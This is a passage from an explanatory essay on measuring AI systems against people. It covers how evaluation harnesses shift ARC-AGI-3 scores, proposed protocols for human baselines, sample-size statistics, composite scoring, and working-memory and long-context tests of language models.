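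OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see a list of its past moves and some brief notes, but it had lost the plans behind them and had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was defending its own product, but ARC Prize's results for Astra two months later are consistent with this finding.

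Since the weights and the games stayed the same, the extra points came from what the system carried over between moves. This difference in temporal continuity came from software around the model. The choice of harness also affects how fair the comparison with people is. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning removes something every human tester had. But no tester had anything like a complete record of her earlier thoughts. Neither harness reproduces the human conditions, which is a good reason to publish both results, as ARC Prize now does.

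Comparing scores from different harnesses is harder to defend. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, still eight times Sol's, so most of the improvement remains.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They expect that testing the model alone will become impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and uninformative, because nobody uses the model on its own. They admit that counting the tools is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Including tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can search the internet, questions about historical events no longer measure its memory.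 A test of the vendor's claim about memory therefore needs the agent's search tool switched off, even if the bank would leave it on in practice.

People can also build their own knowledge of a task into a harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers 2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one familiar game with a hand-crafted harness, at a time when every leading model scored below 1% on the whole test. ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who wrote the harness. This distinction is less clear for Astra, because ARC Prize gave it only a place to run code and it wrote its own maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. ARC Prize still treats the result as the combined performance of a model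 and its tools, since the human testers had nothing similar.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. This is good evidence that it learns these games in fewer moves than the median member of the public who finishes them. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

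### A protocol for human comparisons

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a three-stage protocol that would settle many of these choices in advance. In the first stage, testers give a system a wide range of tasks covering ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.

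In the second stage, a large representative sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. In the third, testers calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile. Active working memory is closest to what Burnell and colleagues call attention capacity, the amount of information a system can focus on at once. Much of temporal continuity falls under memory, which in their scheme includes remembering to carry out a plan and discarding outdated information.

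The protocol requires that each task stay private, to prevent contamination, and target a single faculty. The second requirement concerns *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A task can meet either requirement without meeting the other. A question that appeared in the training data may be an excellent test of reasoning for anyone who hasn't seen it, while a new question may be a poor test of working memory if a system can answer it by searching. Hendrycks and colleagues describe systems whose strengths hide their weaknesses, such as one that can't store new experiences and instead puts an entire history into a huge context window. That system passes an apparent memory test until the task needs weeks of accumulated material.

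Contamination is easier to check for than poor construct validity. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions or writing similar new ones. A sharp fall in the score afterwards is a sign that the system had learned the originals. A gap between scores on public and private items is harder to interpret. With the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official test, but the public games may be easier.

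A system that scored above the human median on all ten faculties would be more consistently capable than most of the people it was compared with. Burnell and colleagues say that such a system can match at least half of the sample, but far fewer than half of people are themselves above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would be. The true share must be higher, because people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others.

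The protocol is still a proposal. The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues published describe hypothetical systems and include no results from real people or models. They consider existing tests inadequate and report large gaps in the coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The vendor's claim about keeping a whole program in mind would fall under attention. Burnell and colleagues are working with academic researchers on private tests to fill the gaps.

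### Difficulty as a share of the population

A percentile depends on who was in the sample. Romero and colleagues try to get around this by tying the difficulty of a task to the share of all living people who could do it. The level of a task is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3. In principle this puts every test on the same scale, and a system's level on any ability indicates how rare that ability is among people.

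Romero and colleagues started from an existing scheme in which a language model reads a question and rates it on 18 kinds of demand, using written guidelines. The scheme assumed that each step up in rating makes success ten times rarer. When they compared the ratings with results from real tests, they found a factor of about 32 for volume (roughly, how much material a task involves), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. A machine that gained two levels in each would therefore have made very unequal progress. Going up two levels makes success about a thousand times rarer for volume but only about 26 times rarer for knowledge, and the comprehension rating barely predicts how many people would succeed.

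The weak point is p, because nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues used published results and tested no new people. The results came from international school tests, a set of reasoning puzzles called ICAR, a large British health study and ReliabilityBench, a collection of questions for testing language models. For each question, they told language models how well the tested group had done, described that group and the world's population, and asked what share of the world would get it right.

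They tested this method where the answer was known, by giving the models the results of a subgroup, such as women or the people of one country, and asking for the success rate of everyone who took the test. On the ICAR puzzles, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the subgroups' own rates. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was between 0.5 and 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated better with the true rates, at about 0.83.

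TIMSS is probably the better guide to how well the method would work for the whole world, because it covers many countries and school systems. Even the ICAR check was fairly easy, since the members of each subgroup were also part of the larger group. Romero and colleagues argue that better models and calibration could close the gap. For now, the scale is useful for stating claims about rare abilities, but a figure like "one person in a thousand" rests on a language model's estimate.

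### How many people a claim needs

Testing people directly avoids that problem, but it takes a lot of people to say anything about rare ability. Suppose the vendor's agent beats 100 programmers picked at random. If a share p of all programmers could beat it, the chance that none of those 100 would do so is (1 − p)^100. With p at 3%, that chance is 4.8%. Setting it to exactly 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

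The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3% of programmers could beat the agent. It can't show that none could. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| People tested, all of whom lose | Share who might still win (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 9.5% |
| 100 | up to 3% |
| 300 | up to 1% |
| 2,995 | up to 0.1% |

To support a claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one person in a thousand could beat the agent, a tester needs about 3,000 people (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999), all of whom must lose. If one person wins, the tester needs about 4,700. ARC Prize had only ten people try each game, so a machine that beat all ten might still lose to a quarter of the population.

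The calculation assumes that the tester draws people at random from the group the claim is about. Volunteers who can spend a weekday at a test centre in San Francisco, where ARC Prize ran its sessions, aren't a random sample of humanity. The calculation also assumes that anyone who is better than the machine will beat it. If a better programmer would win a contest only half the time, because of a bad day or a lucky run by the machine, then up to 5.9% of the group could still be better than a machine that beat 100 people.

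Enlarging the sample eventually stops being worthwhile. If a million people could do a job, the top one in a thousand is still a thousand people. To claim that no person could do what the agent does, researchers should find the best people and test them, as chess programmers did when they challenged the world champion. Burnell and colleagues mention beating the best person in the sample as a stronger test than reaching the 99th percentile, but warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best of 3,000 people is likely to be better than the best of 100, so "beat everyone we tested" means little unless the sample size is given.

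### Why the scores should stay separate

Even a well-chosen human baseline can lose its value if the tester adds all the scores into one total. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

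GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for working memory, but its results varied widely by type of input. It scored 2 out of 2 for text, where typical tasks are putting a few nonsense words in alphabetical order or adding a number to a list and reversing the list. It scored 0 out of 2 for sound, where the tasks include judging whether two sequences of tones are the same. It scored 1 out of 4 for images and video, and 1 out of 2 for tasks that combine the senses. Someone who knew only the total would therefore underestimate GPT-5 on text, such as code, and overestimate it on sound, such as recorded phone calls.

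The choice of average can greatly change the overall score for such results. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the ordinary average lets a strength make up for a total failure. He prefers averages that penalize uneven scores, such as the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. Converted to percentages, GPT-5's four working-memory results are 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 44%, or 40% with the original weights, while their geometric mean, as Fourati calculates it, is 1.9%.

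Fourati gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58% across all ten abilities (the current version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper has 57%) and a geometric mean of 16%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. The result depends heavily on that choice. With the scores in the current version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, replacing the zero with one millionth gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while replacing it with 1% would give about 39%. If GPT-5's score for memory storage improved from zero to 30%, its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from about 15% to about 54%.

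His preferred measure averages the results of a range of formulas, from the ordinary mean to ones harsher than the geometric mean, and gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. In support, he notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the games above. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to match.

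Fourati is right that some weaknesses can't be offset. An agent that forgets what it has ruled out will struggle with a fault that takes weeks to find, however well it reasons. But which weaknesses matter depends on the job. Failing at tones is no handicap in debugging a payment system, just as a deaf programmer can be excellent. A formula that penalizes every zero would still lower the agent's score severely. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their total could mislead and recommend reporting the profile with it.

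Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weigh them. For any formula for scoring intelligence, someone could propose another that is about as plausible but gives a very different result. They call the intelligence of AI systems *strange* because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same domain.

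If they are right, a single odd failure or a single success is weak evidence about a system's general ability. Image classifiers can mistake an altered picture for something no person would see in it, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A high IQ test score may go along with other abilities in people, but that doesn't show that the same is true of machines. On this view, the vendor can't claim that its agent has a better working memory in general because it succeeded with one hard fault, and a critic can't dismiss the agent because it miscounted the lines in a file.

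However, Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many AI capabilities correlate closely with the computing power used to train the models. If so, a single number may predict much of how a new model will compare with older ones. But a number that ranks models does not necessarily show how any of them compares with people, and a model can rise in the ranking while still failing at something most adults find easy.

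Separate scores also need a scale that extends beyond human performance. GPT-4 already had full marks for working memory in text, so GPT-5 could not improve on them, and the score doesn't show whether either model can handle ten items or a thousand. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to check whether a system has reached the level of an educated adult, and full marks are enough to show that. Measuring how far a system exceeds people requires a test that keeps adding items until both the people and the machine fail.

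## Testing how many items can be held and related at once

Psychologists have long used tests that add items until people fail, such as the digit-span test. A person sees or hears a list of digits one at a time and then repeats it in order, and the lists get longer until the person makes too many mistakes. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average span of 6.88 digits for 50 people recruited online, and 5.90 when people had to repeat the digits in reverse.

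These results are close to the "seven, plus or minus two" that George Miller made famous in 1956. Miller argued that the span depends more on the number of *chunks*, units that a person already knows as a whole, than on the number of digits or letters. One of his examples was the psychologist Sidney Smith, who learned to translate groups of zeros and ones into ordinary numbers and could then repeat back 40 binary digits.

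Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that seven is too high an estimate of how many items people can hold at once, because people in span tests rehearse the list and group its items. When experimenters prevent this, for example by making people repeat an irrelevant word aloud or by ending the list without warning, people keep only three to five chunks.

### Slots, shared resources and interference

Coloured squares are harder to rehearse or group than digits. In one common test, N squares flash up briefly, and about a second later one of them returns in either its old colour or a new one. Suppose a person remembers K of the squares. The square that returns is one of these with probability K/N, and otherwise she guesses. Guessing raises her rate of correctly reporting a change (the hit rate, H) and her rate of reporting a change that didn't happen (the false-alarm rate, F) by the same amount, so subtracting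 one from the other cancels it out:

K = N(H − F)

Someone who sees eight squares, detects 70% of the changes and wrongly reports a change 20% of the time remembers 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4 squares. Estimates of three or four are typical.

The formula assumes that memory has a fixed number of slots, so a person either remembers a square's colour or doesn't. On a rival account, people divide a limited resource among all the squares, so their memory of each colour gets less precise as more squares appear. On a third account, the colours stay in memory but interfere with each other when the person tries to use one.

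Experimenters have tried to decide between these accounts by asking people to pick the remembered colour from a continuous wheel, but the dispute is still open. If memory has slots, answers should be either close or pure guesses. If people share out a resource, precision should fall as soon as a second square is added, and several studies found that it does. If items interfere, people should often report the colour of the wrong square, which they also do. Defenders of slots reply that precision stops falling at about three squares, after which people guess more often.

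The cause of the human memory limit matters for machines because it affects whether extra storage would help. If people have too few memory slots, a machine with more storage should do better. But if the limit comes from interference between items, more storage could even worsen performance, because each item would have more others interfering with it.

Expertise makes it harder to measure how many items a mind can hold. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student whose digit span rose from 7 to 79 after some 230 hours of practice. He was a runner and remembered groups of digits as running times, such as 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a fast mile. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span dropped to about six. He had learned to pack more digits into each chunk, but his underlying capacity seems not to have changed. A language model trained on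 thousands of retry loops might likewise treat a whole loop as one unit, so the test material has to be unfamiliar to both the model and the people.

### How many variables people can relate

A person who can remember four things may not be able to work out how they affect each other. The psychologist Graeme Halford used the term *relational complexity* for the number of things someone must consider together in a single step. "Larger than" relates two things. Addition relates three, because any two of the numbers determine the third. A proportion such as a/b = c/d relates four. People can lower the complexity by splitting a problem into successive steps or by chunking, which means treating several things as one, but chunking hides the relations between those things. Someone who treats speed as a single quantity has to separate it into distance and time again to see what happens when the distance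 doubles.

Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested the limit in 2005 with statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, heavy traffic might add more double debits when automatic retries are on than when they are off, which is a two-way interaction. If that difference is larger on the new server than on the old one, the interaction is three-way. Academic staff and graduate students interpreted bar graphs of such interactions. They were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones.

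Participants had the data in front of them, so their difficulty was not in remembering it. The experiment is therefore the closest human evidence to the vendor's claim about relating many pieces of a program. But it was small, and each extra variable doubles the number of bars to read, which could account for some of the decline. It also measured only what people can do in one sitting. A participant who calculated each difference on paper could have worked through a five-way interaction, even without seeing it as a whole.

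### The N-back test and its lures

Most of the work on language models uses the N-back test instead. A person sees a stream of letters and says for each one whether it matches the letter N positions earlier. With N = 2, a short stream might go like this:

| Position | Letter | Letter two back | Correct answer | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | none | no match | |
| 2 | F | none | no match | |
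| 3 | B | B | match | |
| 4 | K | F | no match | |
| 5 | K | B | no match | K appeared one back |
| 6 | B | K | no match | B appeared three back |

At each step she has to compare the new letter with the right earlier one, drop the oldest letter and shift the rest along. Positions 5 and 6 are *lures*, letters that appeared recently but at the wrong distance. Someone who relies only on a feeling that they just saw the letter will get position 3 right and both lures wrong.

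Accuracy is a poor score for this test. If a third of the letters are matches, a person who always answers "no match" is right 67% of the time. Researchers prefer d-prime (d′), which measures how well someone separates matches from non-matches:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. Someone with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. Someone who says "match" equally often whether or not there is one has a d′ of 0.

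The score depends heavily on which non-matches the test includes. At N = 2, the models in a study described below typically answered "match" to 79% of lures one position away from the target, but to only 4% of other non-matches. With a hit rate of 90%, d′ is 0.48 if calculated from those lures alone and 3.03 if calculated from the other non-matches. If a quarter of the non-matches are lures, the overall false-alarm rate is about 23% and d′ is about 2.0. A test with few lures could therefore give a high score to a system that is mostly noticing familiar letters.

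A 6-back test requires more updating than a 2-back test and adds more competing letters, but each answer still compares only two letters, so n-back is a poor measure of relational complexity.

### The dispute over GPT-3.5

Gong, Wan and Wang reported in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2024) that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, had a working memory limit "strikingly similar" to the human one. They gave it n-back tasks with N = 1, 2 and 3, using 50 sequences of 24 letters for each N and presenting one letter at a time. Based on the task's overall difficulty, they defined a model's capacity as the N at which d′ drops to around 1, which was N = 3 for GPT-3.5. People's performance also drops markedly at N = 3. The model's limit stayed at about three when they told it after each letter whether it had been right, or asked it to explain its answers.

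The threshold of 1 is a convention, and a low score can have causes other than limited memory. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that the weaker models were doing a different task. To see what each model retrieved, they had it write out the letter it was comparing with the current one. When instructed to do 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B named the correct letter only 9% of the time and almost always named the previous letter instead, so it was doing 1-back nearly perfectly. Gemma 2 27B began with 2-back but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through the sequence, and feeding it more 1-back answers made the drift worse. GPT-3.5 performed at a similar level, with 51% on 2-back and 43% on 3-back.

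Llama 3.1 70B, the best model tested, named the correct letter 99% of the time on 2-back and 93% on 3-back. On 10-back, 72% of its same-or-different answers were correct, only slightly above the 67% it would have scored by always answering "different". With worked examples of every level from 1-back up, it scored 85%. Writing down the retrieved letter may also have helped the model. Still, the results are evidence against a fixed limit of three for language models in general, and they show that testers need to check which task a model is actually doing.

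*Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later found the same kind of drift using positions on a grid instead of letters. It compared the strength of the models' preference for "match" with the correct answers under 1-back, 2-back and 3-back rules. Whatever the instruction, the preferences fitted 1-back best. The models also did better on larger grids, largely because fewer positions repeat there by accident and act as lures. Gong and colleagues had seen the same improvement in GPT-3.5 and guessed that interference caused it.

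*Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that N-back doesn't measure working memory in models at all. People have to remember each letter after it disappears, but a model can look letters up because the entire sequence stays in its context. The test certainly doesn't measure storage in models, which makes their errors more interesting, because a model that still has every letter available shouldn't need to forget any.

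### Finding an item and using it

These errors have two main explanations. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (Gong and Zhang) attributes them to attention. Attention weights must add up to one, so a model that can't sharply distinguish neighbouring positions will give some of the target's weight to the letters beside it. The other explanation is interference, in which attention reaches the right letter but the content of other letters distorts the answer. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) found signs of interference across a diverse set of models. The models' internal representations of different items overlapped, and suppressing some of the information about item content improved performance.

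Both explanations predict mistakes on lures, so counting mistakes can't decide between them. Dongyu Gong, the lead author of the GPT-3.5 study, looked inside models during individual errors. Gong's *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (October 2026) tested 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters (trained weights). Median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. Drift to another task explains little of this decline, since a rule other than the instructed one fitted the answers best in only 14 of 90 cases, all from small models at N = 4 or higher.

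Gong identified the attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer) that matter most for the task by running each model on two sequences that differed only in the target letter, then copying the output of one head from the first run into the second. If this restored much of the first run's answer, the head was important. He then measured where the five most important heads put their attention when the model missed a true match. Their attention was off the target in only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. In most misses, these heads attended to the right letter but the model still gave the wrong answer.

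In more than 90% of mistakes on lures, by contrast, a neighbouring line, usually the lure's, got more attention than the target. Gong argues that heads would produce this pattern if they searched for the current letter wherever it appeared. He thinks the mistake comes afterwards, when the model treats a match at the wrong distance as a match at the right one.

To test whether the models had the information to avoid this, he trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to tell matches from lures. He scored both the probe and the models by how often a random match ranks above a random lure, where 0.5 is chance. At N = 2, the models' preferences scored a median of 0.63, and the probe scored 1.00. The probe also identified 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches. The models' internal vectors encoded where the letter was, but the models barely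 used that information in their answers.

A probe can pick up information that plays no part in a model's behaviour, so the strongest evidence comes from changing the models. Sharpening the main heads' attention raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about each non-target item's letter raised it by 0.60, and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. The false-alarm rate fell from 20–30% to about 10%, while the hit rate hardly changed. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen information had no effect. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, d′ on 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38.

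Gong's simplified account of why one change works so much better can be written as

d′ = (S − b) / √(D² + Z²)

S is how far a true match moves the model's decision towards "match", and b is how far lures move non-matches the same way. D is the spread that the other letters add to the decision, and Z is the spread from everything else. For example, if S = 3, b = 1, D = 1.5 and Z = 1, d′ is 1.11. Removing half of the other letters' content halves both b and D, which raises d′ to 2.00. Sharpening one head removes only the content that head lets through, so if that is 5% of the total, d′ rises only to 1.18. The formula doesn't explain why removing half of the content worked better than removing all of it.

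The experiment supports interference over imprecise attention as the explanation for the errors, most clearly for missed matches. It doesn't offer a way to improve an agent, because the experimenter has to know which letter is the target before removing the others. If the same weakness affects code, an agent looking for the double debit could find the line that sets the retry limit and still use the value from a similar line elsewhere in its reasoning.

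### What the small models leave open

The models Gong tested date from 2019 to 2024, and all are probably far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. They had to answer with a single symbol, so they couldn't reason in writing, and the prompt showed them the correct answers to all earlier letters. Removing competing content helped larger models more, so there was no sign that the problem faded with size, but a range of 14 billion parameters is too small to extrapolate from.

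There is also good evidence that training could remove the limit. Xiong and colleagues found that a model with only two layers can learn such tasks perfectly. In Gong's experiments, two-layer models trained on N-back with learned position codes had a d′ above 6 at every N. The pretrained models' weakness therefore comes from what they learned, not from their basic design. A company could train a model to do very well on N-back without improving its grasp of a large program.

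### Current models, with and without written reasoning

Wang and colleagues ran several memory tests on people and on nine models in 2026. In their update test, people and models read where various characters live, some characters move, and the score is the number of current addresses they can keep track of. These are the averages under the basic instructions:

| Test | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on |
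|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span | 6.9 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reverse digit span | 5.9 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| N-back accuracy (N = 1 to 3) | 87% | 93% | 98% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Addresses after updates | 6.8 | 8.8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The models' digit spans are only lower bounds because they reached the maximum list length of 20. They are also weak evidence about active working memory, because a model can copy the digits from its context, while the people could no longer see them. The models beat people only modestly on N-back, and without d′ or separate scores for lures, nobody can tell whether these models still make the mistakes that Gong found. Written reasoning made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B because the model had almost no room to improve.

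Results for other models show that such scores can easily mislead. One version of Qwen3-30B scored 0% on N-back, while the version trained to reason in writing scored 100%. Guessing on a same-or-different question would get about half the answers right, so the zero probably reflects answers in the wrong format. On the address test, the first version did better, scoring 10 to the reasoning version's 4.6.

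Reversing a list requires some manipulation as well as storage, and studies disagree about how well language models do it. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models repeat digits in order almost perfectly but "collapse" when they have to reverse them, whereas most of Wang and colleagues' models reversed 20 digits almost without error. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024. All of them could repeat 50 digits, but their accuracy at reversing 15 ranged from 0% to 83%. The studies used different models, prompts and list lengths, any of which could explain the disagreement.

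De Langis and colleagues also gave their models a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. People typically sort 70% to 80% of the cards correctly, and every model did much worse. Two small reasoning models did better at ignoring distracting symbols in a single question, but reasoning didn't help them keep up with the changing rule. A large memory span evidently doesn't guarantee good control over which information to use and which to drop.

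Old information may be a particular problem for models. *Unable to Forget* (2025) covers models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters and finds that accuracy falls in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of interference from earlier items, with no sign of levelling off. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), older items disrupted newer ones more than the reverse in every model tested, the opposite of the usual human pattern. So people and models both suffer from interference, but not necessarily of the same kind.

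In the broadest comparison of models with and without written reasoning, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a string of identical items and asked how many there were. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. A person making tally marks could keep counting indefinitely, but the median capacity among the models was 50 items and the highest was 627. The median model failed after 0.045% of its context window.

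In 77 pairs of tests on the same model, turning on written reasoning left the median capacity unchanged while using a median of 224 times as many tokens. It improved performance at tracking objects severalfold. Dai and Fan explain the difference by arguing that written notes help only when each one refers to something the model can find again. A model can write that the ball is now in the red box, but writing "37 so far" doesn't help if it can't identify which of the identical items was the 37th.

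Dai and Fan tested six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and found a gap like Gong's between the information a model holds and the answers it gives. Beyond the point where a model lost count, its early layers still carried a rough signal of the total, but later layers no longer turned that signal into the right answer. Dai and Fan also had two models do a second task while counting. Following a chain of references cut Claude Sonnet 5's capacity to 67% of normal, but most other combinations had little effect beyond that of the extra text. These results are only weak evidence that the tasks draw on a single shared resource.

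Counting is also sensitive to format. One leading model could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. Dai and Fan don't claim that a model has to count well to do long tasks. Since a count needs only a running total, even a perfect score wouldn't show how many different things a model can relate.

### Varying storage, updating and relating separately

Testing the vendor's claim requires three series of questions. Each series changes one demand and keeps the others as constant as possible, and all three can use invented payment systems.

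| Series | What changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Number of settings: 4, 8, 16, 32 and up | No setting changes its value | What is the value of this setting? |
| Updating | Number of changes: 0, 4, 16, 64 and up | Eight settings | What is its value now? |
| Relating | Number of conditions that interact: 1 to 4, then more | One table of double-debit rates | Is this effect larger here than there? |

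In the storage and updating series, the tester can pad the shorter versions with irrelevant lines so that all versions are the same length, because length alone can make a task harder. Some questions should offer a lure, such as the setting's previous value or the current value of a similarly named setting, and the tester should score these questions separately. The number of possible values must also stay constant, or accidental repeats will change the number of lures, as they did on Liang and colleagues' grids.

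To test how many items can be related at once, a tester can use a table of 16 rates covering every combination of four conditions, each present or absent, such as heavy traffic, retries, the new server and night-time processing. Questions can range from the effect of one condition, which requires comparing two rates, to a four-way interaction, which depends on all 16. The table stays in view and is the same size for every question. To test more than four conditions, the tester would start again with a larger table and use it for every question.

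Harder interactions also need more arithmetic. A two-way interaction takes three subtractions, a three-way takes seven and a four-way takes 15. Each question therefore needs a control with the same number of unrelated subtractions. If accuracy falls much faster on the interactions than on the controls, the difficulty comes from relating the conditions rather than from the amount of calculation.

Practice questions with feedback should come first. People should then take the test twice, once from memory and once with the material in view and paper to write on. The agent should also take it twice, once answering immediately and once with written reasoning, with code tools off both times. The tester should check whether wrong answers would be correct for a different task, as Hu and Lewis did.

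If the agent stays accurate with six or eight interacting conditions when it has to answer immediately, while even the best programmers fail at five, the vendor has good evidence that the agent has a larger active working memory. If the agent has to write out its reasoning to reach that accuracy, it is fairer to compare it with programmers who have paper, and its advantage may be that it can follow many steps without a mistake. If it does better only on storage, it has shown that it can look things up, which the bank's search tool already does.

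## Testing how much of a long input can be used together

The 16 double-debit rates in the test above fit on half a page. The bank's program has several million lines, and a context window of a million tokens holds perhaps 100,000 of them. To use that text, the model has to find the relevant lines, combine their contents and compare them. An active working memory of a million tokens would let it do this with any number of lines, anywhere in the window.

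*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) makes a similar distinction between having a memory store and using it. *Cognitive Workspace* (An, 2025) argues that a context window is passive, whereas people actively choose what to keep at hand. An's system reused stored material 58.6% of the time, compared with 0% for an ordinary retrieval system, but this is thin evidence because the ordinary system keeps nothing between questions and could only have scored zero.

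### Finding one sentence

The simplest test of how a model uses a long input is the needle in a haystack. A tester hides a sentence such as "The retry limit is seven" in a long, irrelevant text, then asks for the retry limit. This tests only whether the model can find information in a single place in the text. Because the question and the sentence both contain "retry limit", a model can pass by matching words, as a text editor's search box does.

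OpenAI's MRCR test makes matching harder. The input is a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for similar pieces of writing, such as poems on one topic, and the model has to reproduce a particular one, say the third. In the version that companies now report, there are eight such pieces. The scores vary widely:

| Model | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
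| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256,000) | 78.3% (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256,000) | 32.2% (1 million) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% (128,000) | 26.3% (1 million) |

The Astra scores come from the programmer Simon Willison and the Claude scores from the website All Things How. Google published the Gemini scores in November 2025, and they are taken here from R&D World. Comparisons between companies are rough, and *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns that scores from different sources are not comparable. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* gives 76% for Opus 4.6 at a million tokens.

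The two Claude models are easier to compare, and the newer one was much worse at retrieving text from a long input. Yet its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, was higher, at 64.3% compared with 53.4% for the older model. A vendor therefore can't use success at fixing programs as evidence that a model retrieves text well from a long input.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed the important words shared by the question and the hidden sentence that answers it. For example, one hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

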